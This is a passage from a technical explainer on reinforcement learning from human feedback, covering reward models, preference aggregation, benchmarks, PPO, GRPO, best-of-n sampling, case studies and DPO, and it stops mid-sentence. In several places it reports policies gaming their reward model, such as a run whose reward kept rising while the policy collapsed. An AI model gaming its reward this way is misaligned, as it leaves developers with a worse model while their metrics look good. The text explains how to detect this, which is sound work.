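The combined model was worse at judging helpfulness than the model trained only on helpfulness, and far worse at rejecting harmful responses than the model trained only on harmlessness. Harmful responses gained points for being helpful, and in a quarter of cases this outweighed the harm, even though nobody had labelled those responses as better overall. Microsoft AI avoids this trade-off by giving unsafe responses the minimum reward.

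### Transitive preferences

If response A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how often A should beat C. The score gaps add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 84% of the time. A developer can check this by collecting comparisons of all three pairs.

People can break even the weaker rule. Suppose an annotator picks whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities:

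- *Accuracy:* A is best, then B, then C.
- *Brevity:* B is best, then C, then A.
- *Tone:* C is best, then A, then B.

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B for its accuracy and tone, B to C for its accuracy and brevity, and C to A for its brevity and tone. No set of scores, one per response, can reproduce this cycle. If the preferred response in each pair wins 70% of the time and all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair, even though the annotators' choices follow a clear pattern.

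Lambert says that preferences can become intransitive when the choice is complex, but gives no estimate of how often this happens with language model responses. He also notes that the usual justification for a single score, a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, requires preferences to be transitive and meet several other conditions. Real preferences also change over time and depend on how the question is framed. A reward model can still be useful if it gives an approximate order, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the order is right.

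### The same scale for everyone

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of the students giving feedback have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying. Mentioning the grant is worth −1 unit to each of them and 10 units to each of the other 20%. The average value per student is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

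But only 20% of the comparisons favour the response that mentions the grant, so the reward model scores it lower than the other response by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. Training the chatbot on this reward would make it mention the grant less often. The comparisons don't record how much each student cared, and more comparisons from the same students would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

With more than two responses, the fitted score doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives. Suppose there are three answers to a question and two groups of annotators:

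| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% want brevity | One line | A paragraph | A page |
| 40% want an explanation | A paragraph | A page | One line |

The one-line answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The paragraph beats the one-line answer 40% of the time and the page-long answer every time, so its average is 70%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these results gives the paragraph a score 0.3 higher than the one-line answer, even though 60% of annotators prefer the one-line answer. Without the page-long answer in the dataset, the one-line answer would score higher. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

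A compromise may be a good result here, since nobody ranks the paragraph last. But the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the page to the paragraph, the paragraph's average would fall to 40% and the one-line answer would win.

The Borda count averages how high each person ranks a response among the alternatives, instead of how much they value it. Someone who would be badly hurt by a response therefore has little more influence than someone who mildly dislikes it. If the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order by average value. Otherwise, provably no deterministic method can recover that order in every case from comparisons alone.

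A reward model can show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. On the combined HH-RLHF data, when the models judged responses by the low end of the range, the share of harmful responses they preferred fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) can represent a response that one group loves and another hates as two separate peaks. Its predictions had more distinct peaks where repeated human annotations showed more disagreement. However, standard reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the developer still has to choose the average, the low end or something else.

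### Checking the reward model on new pairs

The basic test is accuracy on held-out pairs: how often the reward model gives the chosen response a higher score on comparisons it wasn't trained on. A perfect score isn't possible if the labels contain errors. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct and the model picks the better response with probability $a$, its measured accuracy is

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q),$$

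provided that the two kinds of error are independent. A perfect model scores only $q$.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose comparisons they hadn't been trained on. The highest accuracy they could have reached depends on why the labellers disagreed. If careless errors were the only cause, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the reward models would be picking the better response about 79% of the time. If opinion was evenly divided on 55% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.5%, and the reward models would be close to it. To find out how much room for improvement remains, a developer needs repeated labels for some of the held-out pairs.

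The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers doesn't cap a reward model's accuracy, because the model only has to predict the crowdworkers. Siththaranjan and colleagues' model predicted 72.6% of the crowdworkers' helpfulness choices.

Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Multiplying every score by 3 leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the predicted win probability in the worked pair from 0.69 to 0.92. If responses with that gap actually win 69% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.62 to 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every comparison. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps, so exaggerating them affects training.

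A *calibration* test detects this. The developer groups the held-out pairs by the model's confidence and checks how often the response it scored higher was the preferred one. For pairs with a predicted probability near 0.7, this should happen about 70% of the time. If the model is overconfident by a similar factor throughout, dividing all its scores by a constant corrects this without changing any ranking.

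### RewardBench 2

Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, so developers also use public benchmarks. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. Five parts of the test cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

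The last part, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" would train a policy to give the same answer every time.

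*Skill-RM* listed these averages in June 2026:

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B with the *Skill-RM* procedure | Judge | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Judge | 81.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Judge | 79.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 64.9 |

The 8B Skywork model has the same score in Malik and colleagues' own results, where it ranks first. Its average combines very different scores, such as 98.4 for staying on topic and 66.3 for following precise instructions. RewardBench 2 is also much harder than the original RewardBench. A related Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B scores 93.7 on the original and about 78 on RewardBench 2.

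Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *VERA* (2026) points out that a judge that only picks a winner produces no score gaps, so the judge's Ties result, and any average that includes it, can't be compared with the published ones. Scores also depend on how many responses the judge chooses from. *R-Align* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on pairs, where guessing scores 50%, and reports 87.9, which is higher than anything in the table. The 14B judges in *VERA* average about 67.

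An average can also hide a serious failure. In *VERA*, further training on general preference data cut an 8B judge's accuracy on safety from 81.4% to 50.4%. Its average fell by less than two points because it improved in the other areas.

### Does higher accuracy give a better policy?

Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers care about the policy that training produces, and the evidence that accuracy predicts its quality is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

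RewardBench 2 scores are good predictors of how well reward models do in a simpler use, picking the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

The relationship mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The starting policy, Tülu 3 8B after SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on the same kind of preference data raised this to 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but suitable reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO one.

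The fit between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Reward models built from Llama Instruct, a different descendant of the policy's pretrained model, often failed to improve the policy even when they were among the top scorers. Reward models also did worse when they were trained on a different set of prompts from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading that reward model.

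A benchmark closer to the intended use may better predict a policy's results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, which tests cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

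Two reward models with similar accuracy can also have opposite effects on the policies they train. *R-Align* trained the same 8B policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had performed about equally well on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer watching only the reward wouldn't have noticed the collapse.

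One explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. Misranking two responses that the policy almost never writes barely affects training, but ranking a common bad response above a common good one makes the policy worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors help training, and proposes a version of accuracy that gives more weight to harmful mistakes. The weighted version usually predicted the policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it weakly.

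For now, a developer can use benchmarks to rule out bad reward models but not to choose among good ones. To choose, it is better to have people label a few hundred pairs of the policy's own responses, measure each candidate's accuracy on them, and do a short training run with each of the best two or three. People or independent tests should judge the resulting policies, because the *R-Align* runs show that the reward can keep rising while the policy gets worse.

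## Raising the reward with reinforcement learning

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the policy to score as highly as possible. But the policy might then exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving, as Liu, Shi and Sun warn, so developers maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

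For each nat that a policy moves further from the reference model, it has to gain at least β points of average reward for the move to be worthwhile. At β = 0.1, a move of one nat has to raise the average reward by at least 0.1 points.

### The policy that maximises the objective

This objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Writing the KL divergence as a sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

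$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The last denominator looks like a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

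The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

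Here is the calculation for a prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.972 |
| *Expected reward* | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| *KL divergence (nats)* | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the reference probabilities into 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their total of 2.79 gives the probabilities in the table. Response C becomes the most likely, but A and B keep almost half the probability between them. At β = 0.25 the multiplier for C is $e^8$, or about 2,981, and A and B are left with very little probability.

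A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 at a divergence of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. At β = 1 its objective would be 0.39, lower than both the untrained model's 0.70 and the optimum's 1.03. At β = 0.25 its objective would be 1.60, almost the same as the optimum.

In this formula, adding 100 to every score for a prompt has no effect because the change in $Z$ cancels it, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts do no harm here. But tripling every score has the same effect as dividing β by three, so an overconfident reward model weakens the penalty even when β stays the same. A value of β copied from another project therefore means little unless the two reward models have similar scales.

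The penalty keeps rare responses rare only if β is large enough. If the reference model writes one response a million times less often than another, the two become equally likely at the optimum when the rare one's reward is higher by $\beta\ln 10^6$, or 13.8β. That is 13.8 points at β = 1 but 0.28 points at β = 0.02.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁹⁰ responses of 300 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the optimum by training on sampled responses, while DPO starts by solving the same formula for the reward.

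### One update, step by step

A training run repeats the same loop hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The software computes the log-probability of each response under the policy and the reference model, and subtracts β times the difference from the score.
4. It compares the result with a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward to expect for that prompt. The difference is the response's *advantage*.
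5. It changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", β is 0.1, and the policy writes four responses. The baseline here is their average net reward, 0.8.

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio to reference | Penalty | Net reward | Advantage |
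|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with headings | 2.0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Short and clear | 1.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Vague | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

The reward model gives the response with headings clearly the highest score, but the policy is already about 400 times ($e^6$) as likely as the reference model to write it. The resulting penalty leaves its score barely above the short response's. The wrong answer gets a small bonus because the policy is now less likely than the reference model to write it.

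Step 5 uses the *policy gradient*. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $R$ for the net reward and $b$ for the baseline, the direction that increases the average net reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the gradient of an average into another average, which the software can estimate from samples. The reward model only has to return a number, so a judge or a program that runs tests could replace it.

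Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. Probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. All four net rewards in the table are positive, so without a baseline the update would raise the probability of all four responses, including the wrong one. With enough samples, training would still make the better responses more likely than the others, but it would need many more samples than with a baseline.

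At each position, the gradient on the sampled token's raw score (before the model converts scores to probabilities) is proportional to the advantage times $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. For the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.95 gets a sixteenth of the gradient of one with a probability of 0.2. Most tokens in a fluent response were nearly certain, so the update acts mainly on the few positions where the model gave other tokens a substantial probability.

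### PPO

OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for InstructGPT, and many early attempts to reproduce ChatGPT also used it. PPO extends the basic loop with a learned baseline and a limit on each step.

The baseline comes from a *value network*, or critic, which is another copy of a language model with a single output. At every token, it predicts how much reward is still to come. If the prediction drops from 1.2 to 0.3 just after the policy writes "according to Smith (2019)", the tokens of that citation get an advantage of about −0.9, even if the rest of the response is excellent. Developers usually smooth these estimates over several tokens. PPO also applies the KL penalty at each token, but adds the reward model's score only at the end of the response. The per-token advantages help only if the critic predicts well, and Lambert notes that research hasn't established best practices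 for training a critic from a language model.

Limiting each step matters because generating responses is slow, and developers want to get more than one gradient step out of each batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, $\rho_t$, and maximises

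$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it:

- *Positive advantage.* The update raises the probability until it reaches 0.12. Above that the expression is flat, so the token contributes nothing further.
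- *Negative advantage.* The update lowers the probability until it reaches 0.08, and then stops.
- *Positive advantage, but the probability has fallen to 0.05.* This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters. The full push still applies and brings the probability back up.

The last case differs from the others because of the minimum. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound, which excludes changes in the ratio that would improve the objective but includes those that would make it worse.

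Clipping removes the incentive to go past the limit but doesn't limit the ratio or the KL divergence itself, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Updates for other tokens can still move a probability well past 0.12. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, constrained each step but required a more complicated calculation.

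Clipping also doesn't replace the KL penalty, because only the penalty compares the policy with the frozen starting model. Clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, and that version changes during training. If ten batches in a row each raise a token's probability by 20%, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.62.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it for its general models. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

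$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The four responses about the sky have raw rewards of 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.0, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.76. Their advantages are therefore 1.31, 0.53, −0.53 and −1.31, and every token in a response shares its advantage. Training therefore makes an invented citation in a good response more likely too. The citation only becomes less likely if responses containing it tend to score below their group's mean.

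| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A critic's prediction at each token | Average reward of the group |
| Advantage | Differs from token to token | Same for the whole response |
| KL penalty | Usually subtracted from the reward | Usually a separate term in the loss |
| Limit on each step | Clipped ratio | Clipped ratio |
| Models in use | Policy, reference, reward model, critic | Policy, reference, reward model |
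| Responses per prompt | One is enough | Several |

GRPO saves substantial memory by omitting the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It also suits preference-trained reward models, because their scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Subtracting the group's average removes this offset exactly, whereas a critic has to learn it.

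Dividing by the standard deviation is more doubtful. Five responses that score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 get the same advantages as five that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, although the differences in the first group are probably noise. Chang and colleagues had this problem while training Rufus-Air to search the web. In a group of 16 with a single success, the success gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or by a tenth of one. They compared two training runs that differed only in whether they used the division. The run without it did better at every matched evaluation, with held-out scores between 55.8 and 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7. However, Lambert points out that removing the division gives less weight to difficult prompts that only one or two responses got right, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

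Without the division, GRPO's advantage is almost the same as that of REINFORCE leave-one-out, an older method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the *others* in its group. The two advantages differ only by a factor of $G/(G-1)$.

Newer variants mostly change the ratio. In a long response, one token with an extreme ratio can dominate the update, or clipping can drop scattered tokens from it. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) instead uses a single ratio for each response, averaged over its length. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of the network, and the generation and training software can send the same token to different parts. The ratio is then wrong even before training has changed the model. Chang and colleagues record the routes during generation and reuse them during training.

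Lambert thinks many of these algorithms can be tuned to fit a task and that the data matter more than the choice of algorithm. He also reports that KL penalties have become less common as attention has moved to rewards a program can check, and that many reasoning runs use none. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when the reward is for a correct answer than when it is a learned score.

### Best-of-n sampling

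The simplest way to get higher rewards involves no training at all. The reference model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Choosing this way still changes the distribution of responses, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model like any other policy. Papers commonly give it as

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound, not the exact value those papers had claimed it was. They also showed that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because a fresh response added to the other $n$ has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of being the best.

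| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate over the reference model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

These are wins according to the reward model that did the choosing. People may disagree.

The bound is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice, as with most long answers, but it can be far off for short ones. If a model outputs yes or no with equal probability and the reward model scores yes higher, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The bound is 1.84 nats at $n$ = 16 and keeps growing with $n$. In the three-response example, best-of-4 produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, and the true divergence is 0.56 nats, compared with a bound of 0.64.

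Unlike the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. The probabilities would be the same whether response C had a reward of 2 or 200, so an overconfident reward model does no extra damage. A softened version also uses the sizes of the scores, picking one of the $n$ responses with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the resulting distribution approaches the optimum as $n$ grows, with the remaining divergence shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/n$. For the three-response example with 16 samples, the paper's bound on this divergence is 0.05 nats for β = 1 and 0.21 nats for β = 0.25.

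Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better win rate than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. However, a service using best-of-16 has to generate sixteen responses to every request, whereas reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training. A developer can combine the two approaches by finetuning a model on the responses that best-of-n selects, as Meta did for Llama 2.

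### InstructGPT in 2022

InstructGPT is now history, and its largest model would look weak today. It is still the clearest published demonstration of the whole sequence, which is why later recipes are so often variations on it. OpenAI's data came in three parts:

| Stage | Prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | An example response to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
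| PPO | about 31,000 | Nothing |

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable in training, which made it a poor starting point for the critic, and it would have made PPO need much more compute. Before starting PPO, the team shifted the reward so that the example responses written by labellers scored zero on average.

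*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports β = 0.02, a clipping limit of 0.2, and 256,000 responses in batches of 512. The whole run was 500 batches, with about eight responses to each prompt, which is little training by current standards. In the final version, OpenAI mixed in pretraining text to recover abilities that PPO had damaged.

Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

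GPT-3 was a weak baseline because OpenAI hadn't trained it to follow instructions. When OpenAI put worked examples of instruction-following in GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, and this comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. So PPO added a good deal to imitation, at least for the kinds of prompts OpenAI's customers sent and by the standards in its guidelines.

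Some of the improvement was in factual accuracy. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT models also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, except for the smallest, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. All the InstructGPT models could still go along with a false premise or give a long, hedged answer to a simple question.

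### Rufus-Air in 2026

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, also has a preference stage, which follows SFT and six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use. Chang and colleagues put it last to limit how long the policy trains against a reward it could game. They don't think this order protects what the model learned earlier, since every stage changes the same parameters, so they check for damage after each one.

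They included this stage because responses had grown longer during the earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to responses the policy itself writes.

Amazon used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and prompts from HH-RLHF, without collecting new preferences. The team removed records with missing, empty or faulty responses and used only the prompts from the remaining 75,815 of 112,052 records. For each batch, the policy wrote five responses to each of 768 prompts, and the team trained it on them with GRPO. Amazon released the model from iteration 29. If each iteration was one batch, the policy had trained on about 22,000 prompts by then, less than a third of the set.

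To keep responses short, the team lowered the reward of overlong responses in proportion to their length, but only when the original score was positive. This rule is slightly odd because zero has no special meaning on a Bradley–Terry scale. This reward model gives the chosen responses in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23, so a response with that score would escape the penalty at any length, although the policy's own responses may well score higher.

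The team measured the gains on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts:

| Arena-Hard v2 win rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged these comparisons, which were against responses from an early version of GPT-4. No people took part, so the results don't establish that users would prefer the new model. The team also tracked the reward on the Arena-Hard prompts throughout the run. If those rewards influenced the choice of iteration 29, the final scores are a little too high.

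Scores on the benchmarks the team monitored for other abilities moved by at most 1.3 points, and one of the two mathematics scores didn't change. The gain in creative writing was large but started from a low base. GLM-4.5-Air, another company's finished model built on the same pretrained network, still scores higher than Rufus-Air on that part of the test, at 60.3. Chang and colleagues say they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

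Three choices failed before the team settled on this setup:

- *Using all of HH-RLHF.* Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The filter that solved this looked at the stored responses, which training never used, so it must have worked by removing bad prompts along with them.
- *Using HelpSteer3 prompts.* These cover more varied tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring the policy's responses to them. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
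- *Using instruction-following and agentic prompts.* The reward model couldn't reliably tell whether a response met a complicated set of constraints.

Of the three datasets the team considered, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between chosen and rejected scores, at 6.65 points compared with 4.18 for HH-RLHF. Anyone choosing prompts by how clearly the reward model separated the existing pairs would have picked it. But a reward model can separate two existing responses well and still rank five new ones from a much stronger model poorly. The failure with complicated constraints fits the scalar reward model's weak instruction-following score in *Skill-RM*.

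### Curves to watch during a run

A run can go wrong within a few dozen batches, so developers plot several quantities as it proceeds.

| Curve | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Hardly rises | The reward model can't rank the policy's responses, or β is too high |
| Reward on held-out prompts | Levels off while training reward rises | The policy is memorising the training prompts |
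| Scores from people or an unrelated judge | Fall while the reward rises | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| KL divergence | Climbs quickly for little extra reward | β is too low or the steps are too large |
| Response length | Rises along with the reward | The reward favours length |
| Share of responses cut off at the token limit | Rises | Responses are too long, or the limit is too low |
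| Entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability) | Drops towards zero | The policy is settling on a few stock responses |
| Entropy | Climbs steadily | The policy is becoming more random |
| Share of tokens clipped | Rises sharply | The steps are too large, or the generating and training software disagree |

Chang and colleagues tracked the share of cut-off responses in all their runs. They excluded these responses from the loss in the reasoning and coding stages, so as the share rose, the model learned from less of each batch. In response, they doubled the length limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens during the coding stage. Entropy was a problem in the search stage, where it rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without a KL penalty. With a small penalty, it rose only to 0.94, and the held-out score also rose.

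Reading some responses can show that a curve that looks bad has a harmless explanation. In the same search stage, the number of tool calls per question fell and then climbed again. The saved transcripts showed that searches first became more efficient, and that very long ones then started to succeed more often. Among searches with more than 45 calls, the share that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%. From the curve alone, the fall could have meant that the policy was avoiding its tools, and the rise that it was searching aimlessly.

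Plotting reward against KL divergence from the starting model, instead of against time, also helps. Before training, a developer can measure the average reward of best-of-16 sampling from the starting model, which shows how much reward is achievable at a divergence of roughly 1.8 nats. A policy that has moved 10 nats and still scores below that has drifted far for very little gain in reward.

The reward on held-out prompts can show that the policy has memorised its training prompts, but it can't expose the reward model's own errors, because the same reward model produces it. If the reward model overrates headings, it will overrate them on new prompts too. The training and held-out reward curves can then rise together in a run like the one that collapsed in *R-Align*. To catch this, a judge who had no part in the training, preferably a human, needs to assess a few dozen responses from every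 saved version of the model.

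## Training directly on the pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the objective that RLHF maximises, which is reward minus the KL penalty.

### Solving the optimum for the reward

For a known reward, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by the normalising term $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and asked which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives

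$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$:

$$r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)=\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\Big]-\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\Big].$$

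The two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains only log-probabilities, which the software can read off for any response. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, exactly as for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)\big],\qquad \hat r_c=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}.$$

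The rejected response's $\hat r_r$ has the same form. These two quantities, called *implicit rewards*, replace the reward model's scores. In the earlier example, the three responses had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the best policy at β = 1 changed their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Their implicit rewards are therefore −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the original reward by $\log Z = \ln 2.79 \approx 1.03$, so the gaps between them are still exactly 1. The shift doesn't matter, because comparisons can't determine an offset shared by all responses to a prompt.

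Lambert notes that people often misunderstand this point. DPO does fit a reward model, but the policy itself is that model.

The gradient of the loss is

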